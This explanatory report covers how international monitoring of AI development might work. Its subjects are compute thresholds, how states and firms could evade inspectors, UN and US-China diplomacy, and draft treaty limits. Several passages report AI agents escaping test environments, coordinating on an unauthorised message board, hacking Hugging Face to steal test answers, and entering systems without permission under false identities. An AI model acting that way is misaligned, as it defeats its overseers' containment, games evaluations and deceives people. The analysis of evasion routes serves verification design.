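# International monitoring of AI development: how it would work and whether developers could evade it

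## What a monitoring regime would watch, and why it would start with computing power

Under international monitoring of AI development, governments would use rules, institutions and instruments to check what developers of advanced AI systems are doing and whether they keep to limits that states have agreed. No such arrangement exists. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to work toward a common framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The evidence on whether monitoring would work therefore comes from written proposals, prototypes, and the record of inspection in other fields, above all nuclear weapons.

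Most people who write these proposals admit that their plans are far from finished. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research, though they thought inspectors with physical access to buildings could often make up for missing technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states could eventually check each other with confidence, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), reports that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and calls for more research and testing.

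### Training, inference and the machines that do both

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or code and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Developers usually split training into pre-training, the long first stage, which tends to need the most computing power, and post-training, which adapts the model to follow instructions, reason at length or do a particular job. Inference means running the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question, and does not change the weights.

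Training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic, and both run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple operations at once. A data centre houses, powers, cools and connects the chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of power, roughly what 5,500 American homes use.

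"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and it has two measures that are easy to confuse. One is the total number of arithmetic operations in a job, given in FLOP. The other is the speed of the equipment, in FLOP per second. An H100 manages roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of that speed, the total comes to

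10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A tenth as many chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days, or nearly three years. An inspector therefore can't tell how big a building to look for from the total size of a training run alone, so several draft agreements set one compute threshold for the run and another for the equipment.

Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes, so a state that bans large training runs needs a way to check an operator's claim that its chips only do inference. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and which employed both authors.) Counting the chips isn't enough, because a count shows only what the operator could do with them.

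### Why compute, and not code or data

Developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people, and chips are by far the easiest of these to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out what has become the standard case. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of power, which outsiders can hope to detect. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. The supply chain also runs through so few firms that a regime could watch production near its source. Data, algorithms and trained models have almost none of these properties, because anyone who holds a copy can make another, and the copy takes up almost no space.

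Baker and colleagues considered monitoring electricity, which is also physical and measurable, but preferred compute because power has so many other uses. Tracking AI chips lets inspectors leave most of the economy alone, including the factories and hospitals they would have to examine to account for electricity.

By similar reasoning, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centres, partly because most data centres do little AI work. An estimate they cited put AI's share of data centres' electricity use at less than a fifth when they wrote. Some of the other data centres run classified government networks, which no state will readily open to foreigners. They also worry about distributed training, in which a developer links several sites to train one model. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as one site with 100,000, but are much less conspicuous. Even if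 splitting the work made a training run 30% more expensive, they think a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. In practice they would monitor both chips and new data centres, but they have more confidence in monitoring chips.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, borrows a comparison from arms control to show how hard AI would be to monitor. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, inside a plant full of trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters uneasily between the two. Like a silo, a cluster is a substantial physical installation, with power lines, cooling and networks. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an inspector who looks closely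 enough to tell these uses apart will also learn things the host would rather keep secret.

Governments worry about what AI systems can do, and compute is only a rough measure of that. Scher and Thiergart call pre-training compute a highly imperfect proxy for danger. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Daley adds that models that reason at length can gain new abilities from extra inference, without a new training run. And if a dangerous model's weights are already in circulation, monitors would have to watch its use, which for a small model may require only a laptop.

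Baker and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months because, they argue, monitoring smaller jobs would require inspecting ordinary computer rooms and even consumer hardware. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly concludes that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that checking some other AI activities faces both technical and political barriers. Starting with compute therefore makes sense only while the systems that governments fear take a great deal of it to build. For now, the largest training runs do require that much compute, and they leave traces before the model is finished. Daley therefore defends compute as a warning sign only for the near term.

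### Is the list complete, and is it true?

Most proposals begin with a report by the operator, the company or state body that runs a data centre. Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations with large amounts of AI compute would declare, in confidence, which clusters they own and what they have run on them. A facility that its operator has reported and opened to monitoring is called declared, and one that the operator should have reported but did not is called undeclared. The inspector, who may work for a rival state, an international body or an auditing firm, then checks for completeness (whether every relevant chip is accounted for) and correctness (whether the declared chips are doing what the operator says).

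The two terms come from nuclear inspection. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should test both the correctness and completeness of what a state declares, according to a chronology by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

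Correctness is the easier of the two to check, because the inspector has a known site to visit and chips to count. A declared site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the operator's records account for 21 million of them, the remaining 600,000 are enough for about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at the same 40% of full speed. Whether that gap matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The records may also be false, with a training run entered as customer service. Or they may be accurate and still describe a breach, since an operator might report a model that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices.

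To verify that a declaration is complete, inspectors must show that nothing has been left out. They cannot establish this by visiting known sites, and the IAEA has written that in nuclear inspection the problem cannot be dealt with effectively without a high degree of cooperation from the inspected state. An AI inspectorate would start from a worse position than the IAEA, because owners have already bought and installed large numbers of chips without any duty to report them to an international body.

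### Three ways to break a rule

There are three ways to obtain the computing power for a forbidden training run. The operator of a declared facility could misuse it. Somebody could divert chips that leave the factory after monitoring begins to an undeclared facility. Or an owner could hide a facility whose chips already existed when the agreement took effect.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis of AI agreements on the same division in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory. They give the regime a task for each route: follow new chips from the factory into monitored sites, find undeclared capacity, and keep the monitored sites within the rules. Wasil and colleagues used a coarser division in the earlier *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which listed two violations, unauthorised development and unauthorised data centres.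 Nuclear safeguards are a close parallel. The IAEA's most favourable conclusion about a state is that there is no sign of diverted material, misused facilities or undeclared activity. The agency had reached that conclusion for 74 countries by the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

Chip diversion and hidden facilities overlap, because diverted chips have to be housed somewhere. They are worth treating separately because how well a regime tracks chips affects how long it must search for facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a regime able to track every new chip would need to search for hidden facilities only once, when a state joins. If some chips escaped tracking, the regime would have to keep searching.

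Baker and colleagues conclude that a monitoring regime is about as strong as its weakest check, since a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 95% of misuse at declared sites and 90% of diversions, but only 40% of hidden facilities. If an operator knows this and can choose freely, the regime's detection rate is 40%, and spending more on the declared sites would not raise it. The rule is rough, because real operators may misjudge the odds or find the least guarded route too expensive. It also overlooks the operator who cheats a little in several places at once. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

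Koopmanschap and Barten used this scheme to review eight proposals and found that the proposals address the misuse of monitored sites more than the other two routes. Yet they expect enforcement to fail first against hidden capacity as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

Algorithmic progress could do as much damage as the three, but it does not belong among them. If a new method lets a developer stay under the limit and still produce the system that the limit was meant to prevent, the developer has broken no rule. Daley separates this problem from concealment because fixing it requires changing the rule, not improving inspection.

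### Three kinds of evader

How hard a violation is to detect depends on who commits it. A company acting alone and a government with an intelligence service have very different means of hiding one, though the literature sometimes refers to "the" violator as if they were alike.

A company hiding from its own government might declare a cluster, report three months of customer inference, and use part of the machine to train a model above the limit. The government can demand the company's electricity bills and purchase records, search its premises, and protect an employee who talks. MIRI considers domestic companies less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law, so it thinks some tools designed for rival governments would be overkill. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers to be more likely at a company than in a state.

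A company with the same staff and equipment is harder to deal with when its government helps it, because the government that could have searched it is protecting it instead. Suppose a leading national developer trains an unreported model, and the ministry that receives its reports gives foreign inspectors a clean summary. Inspectors who do find the model must still work out whether the ministry lied or was itself deceived. Baker and colleagues would require governments to report violations. A host government ought to notice a violation on its territory before outsiders do, so its silence would count as a sign of complicity. That seems reasonable as a presumption, but a government may also be silent because its regulator was incompetent and missed the violation.

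In the third case the state hides a programme of its own, as Iraq did while under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. An AI version might be an undeclared training cluster inside a military site. Most of the serious proposals are designed for this case. The draft treaty by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rest on a coalition led by the United States and China, and it needs verification because the parties do not trust each other.

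A state under inspection controls many of the inspector's best sources of evidence. Wasil and colleagues sort monitoring methods by how much cooperation they need: some a country can use unilaterally, some require the other side to admit inspectors, and some depend on agreements about the hardware itself. A regulator may be able to catch a domestic company through its electricity records, but a rival government can see those records only if the utility hands them over. Satellites can photograph a site without the permission that aircraft need to fly over it, but they show only the outside of the building. Even evidence from the chips is less dependable against a state. One proposal is for each chip to confirm its own location using a secret digital key, but MIRI warns that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location.

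## What the United Nations and governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed on a panel of scientists, a recurring conference, several declarations, and a channel through which the United States and China are supposed to tell each other about AI incidents. Some developers have to report large training runs, but those duties come from domestic and EU law.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

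In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states decided to create two UN bodies on AI, and the General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government delegates, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their task is to analyse existing research and report once a year. The panel has no inspectors and no right to see companies' records, and states do not have to act on its reports.

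The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a summary of the panel's first report, from July 2026, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover most of this computing power. But the ranking can include only machines that researchers have heard of, so it can't show that a state has declared everything it owns. The panel's co-chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

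The panel also depends on others to disclose incidents. In September 2026 it described how OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in itself in July. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts the panel's findings.

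The panel presents its reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that many governments come to the UN more to gain access to AI than to restrain it, which would make it hard to negotiate inspections there.

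The Dialogue is non-binding, and its future is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants pointed out that its current mandate allows only one more session. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States opposed the initiative at the Security Council the day before the UN launched it in September 2025. The United States later sent only working-level officials to Geneva.

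### The Security Council takes up AI

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council's fifteen members can impose obligations on every state, although any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. On AI, they have so far only held debates and issued a statement. Britain called the first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, the United States the second in December 2024 and South Korea the third in September 2025.

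By the third meeting, most Security Council members agreed that AI could both help and threaten international peace, but they disagreed about what the Council should do. Security Council Report found that some wanted it to anticipate threats from new technology, while others preferred to leave the issue to the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried about pre-empting talks already under way elsewhere. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the Council's statement stresses that any use of AI must comply with international law but takes no position on jurisdiction.

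France held the presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting for the 23rd, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article in the magazine Le Grand Continent. Between 9 and 13 July, he wrote, OpenAI's models got past the barriers keeping them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had already promised to secure their models better. Barrot added that governments would be naive to think they knew about every such incident.

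France also had to justify bringing AI before a body that deals with peace and security. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical matters more accessible, and that people can use it for peaceful or harmful ends. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

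### What the speakers asked for on 23 September

Bengio told the Council that no country could contain the risks of the most advanced AI models on its own. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also called for fast and accurate incident reports, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly discovered vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe.

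Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to asking for a monitoring regime. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others were keeping their commitments. He also suggested common tests for misuse and loss of control, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share full traces of what their agents do.

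Most of these requests concern finished models and incidents, not the chips and training runs that verification researchers want to monitor. Testing can reveal a model's dangerous abilities only if the tester knows the model exists and has access to it.

Britain backed the companies' call for rules. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said the companies were "telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them". He promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. This went further than what Britain had said a year earlier, when David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations record.

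Britain has published few details since. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an honest broker in his speech to the General Assembly, NTB's *Burnham* reported. On 27 November, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said that full priorities would follow the G20 summit in Miami. Three days later Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control of AI, according to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The principle does not include a way to check compliance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

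### Why Washington refused, and what Beijing supported

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the British idea at the same meeting. He said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new global structures. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official American statement quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. In February, he had told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected such governance, arguing that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back AI adoption, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

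On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said the United States would resist controls as it tried to win the race with China. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump had earlier dismissed the existential threat as a "hoax" and had written that his administration already held great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

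The United States has nevertheless left room for narrower agreements. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said officials were still talking with allies about coordinating their responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States objects mainly to international bodies and general rules. That objection would rule out a UN inspectorate, but perhaps not an agreement in which two governments check each other.

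China took the opposite position on global governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation and equal attention to development and security, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China wanted shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that it did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from inspection.

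It is hard to tell how much oversight China would accept in practice. A government gives up little by supporting UN governance while the United States is blocking it, and it can sincerely want common rules without being ready to open its data centres to foreigners. Russia, which also has a veto, told the Council that states should decide on controls at national level, and that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

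### Declarations by smaller groups

Just before the General Assembly's debate, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI. It calls for binding safety measures for advanced AI but is not itself binding. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not.

Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Its first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes an urgent need for results in transparency, incident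 reporting, risk management and verification. It commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

The Paris Call mentions verification but does not provide for inspectors. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power. The signatories could still make it useful by agreeing on common tests, which a future inspectorate would need. But on the November list of signatories, Canada and France were the only G7 countries, and Google and Meta were absent.

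The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain, including chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration. The State Department plans a platform to record where shipments of chips and minerals come from, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. A monitoring regime would need similar records, but this platform is meant to speed up trade among partners, which do not include China.

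### The United States and China

Two days before the Council meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was discussing a more limited arrangement with China, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington that week, and after the summit the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

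Such a channel could help in a crisis. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But each government would learn only what the other chose to send. A state is unlikely to use the channel to report a secret training programme, and it cannot report an incident that a company has hidden from it or has not noticed.

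Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

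Bessent's statement is therefore the only evidence so far of the agreement on military decisions. Even if the agreement were put in writing, it would govern how armed forces use AI and would not limit training. Compliance would also be exceptionally hard to check, because an observer would have to know how officers in a foreign command reached a decision.

### What the law makes developers report

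The EU has the clearest reporting rule for large training runs. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission. The run described earlier, with 10,000 H100s for 100 days, would exceed the threshold after about 29 days.

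Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months, but those duties depend on how a system is used, for example in recruitment, and not on the size of a training run.

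The United States briefly had a federal rule that was closer to what verification researchers want. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report the clusters and their locations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, is also voluntary.

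Some American states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, three times the size of the example run. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It does not require developers to announce a training run before it starts. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

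China also regulates its developers. Reuters mentions rules on algorithms and training data, and a requirement to label AI-generated content clearly. None of these rules depends on how much compute a developer uses.

### Why this is not verification

Verification gives one party to an agreement grounds for confidence that another is keeping it. Governments have not yet agreed on any limit on AI training to verify, and no state has the right to count another's AI chips.

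Domestic law comes closest to international monitoring, because it can compel a company to hand over information. If a developer sold a model in Europe and hid the true size of its training run, the European Commission could demand the records, examine the model and impose a fine. Its evidence would still come largely from the developer, because the EU AI Act gives it access to models and documents but doesn't create a register of chips to check them against. Someone would also have to give the Commission a reason to doubt the developer's figure.

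A government would face much less risk in hiding a programme of its own. The AI Act applies to models that providers put on the European market, and it exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state could therefore train a model at a military site and keep it there without breaking any European rule. The model would come up in the US–China channel only if that state chose to mention it, and the Security Council would have to rely on intelligence its members were willing to share.

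Even accurate reports under these laws would do little to reassure a rival government. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect the confidential information it receives, including trade secrets and source code. If an American company gave the Commission a full, accurate report on its largest training run, the Chinese government would have no right to read it.

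## What the draft agreements would limit, and how long the limits would hold

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI training. The most detailed is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until somebody can do it safely.

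Inspectors could not check that purpose directly. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and proof that a system met this definition would come too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict training according to what the finished model could do, but nobody can reliably predict that beforehand. They instead limit the number of operations in a training run, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can compare with the chips on site. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, because the treaty presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

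*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for counting operations: tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. The paper also considers the speed of a cluster's memory and of the links between its chips. Both affect how well the cluster can train a model, but they vary too much to make a clear trigger.

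### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. To get approval, a developer would give the treaty's technical body all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to agree in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

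Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall downloaded copies, so the draft forbids large changes to existing models by banning post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used to train strong models of the time, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. They expected models under the limit to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They describe all their figures as guesses that need more study. A limit below what the parties already have is unusual, but it has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

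The way an agreement counts FLOP also matters, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and a developer might claim that low-precision operations should count for less. Under MIRI's draft, the total is the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Lower precision would therefore save the developer time but would not reduce the total.

To enforce these rules, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register its location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site, were connected fast enough or worked on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very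 few individuals.

### What 16 chips could do

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. If they run at 40% of that speed, the times to reach the two main limits are

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 × 0.4) ≈ 1.58 million seconds ≈ 18 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds ≈ 5 years.

The owner of the largest unregistered cluster would therefore need less than three weeks to complete a run that required approval, but five years for one above the absolute ban. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days for the first and two years for the second because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, and 50% utilisation. They accept the 7.3 days because they think training on that scale with current algorithms poses little risk.

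The margin is much smaller for further training of existing models. The same 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months at 40% utilisation, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Someone with an unregistered cluster and a downloaded model could break the post-training rule within a year. The draft's commentary suggests that the technical body might have to lower the cluster threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double those times. But Scher and colleagues already expect a threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find.

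### Four drafts, a thousandfold apart

Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's limits with those in three other proposals, all from 2025: the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The H100 figures in the table below are conversions at 989 trillion operations a second per chip.

| Draft | Training banned above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Cluster banned above | Cluster needs monitoring or a licence above |
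|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

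The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues looks more definite than their text. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often use. A developer that exceeded it would face more scrutiny.

In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days performed 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That run would be illegal under MIRI's draft and under a ban at 10^25. Under the other two, it would need a licence, and the ban would start at almost 30 times as much compute.

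*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal set the same training limits, but *A Narrow Path* sets a lower limit on cluster size. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that Aguirre allows could perform 10^27 operations in about 290 days, while the largest that *A Narrow Path* allows would need almost eight years. Inspectors under Aguirre's rules would therefore have to know what the biggest legal clusters were doing from month to month. Under *A Narrow Path*, the equipment at any single site would be too slow for a quick violation, so inspectors could concentrate on whether anyone was combining several sites.

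### How quickly better algorithms would overtake the limits

Scher and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. A newer estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ 6^t after t years. It will need 100 times less compute when 6^t = 100, which gives

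t = log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

At a threefold gain, the same reduction takes 4.2 years.

Applying this to the drafts requires knowing how much compute the best models take now, which companies seldom disclose. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These figures are lower than outsiders had estimated, and perhaps lower than Anthropic once expected. In early 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

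Suppose a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The next table shows how long it would be before a developer could produce it without exceeding each limit.

| Limit on a training run | At a threefold yearly gain | At a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | already possible | already possible |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

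A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have covered most of 2026's Claude models. The drafts by Miotti and Aguirre would have to rely on their licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP, and in little more than a year a developer could match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today without needing a licence. A ban at 10^25 would stop preventing that capability just as soon. MIRI's ban would prevent it for twice as long, and MIRI's approval rule for smaller runs would still cover it for another two and a half years after that. Existing law has the same weakness, since a developer whose models all stayed under 10^26 FLOP would have none of the duties that California attaches to that threshold.

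These dates assume that efficiency improves steadily, but it may not. A single invention can bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, and they worry that another such advance would come with little warning.

An agreement could also slow the pace. Companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. If a treaty kept researchers from running large experiments, yearly gains would probably be less than sixfold. It is hard to say how much less, because no large part of the field has ever worked under such a limit.

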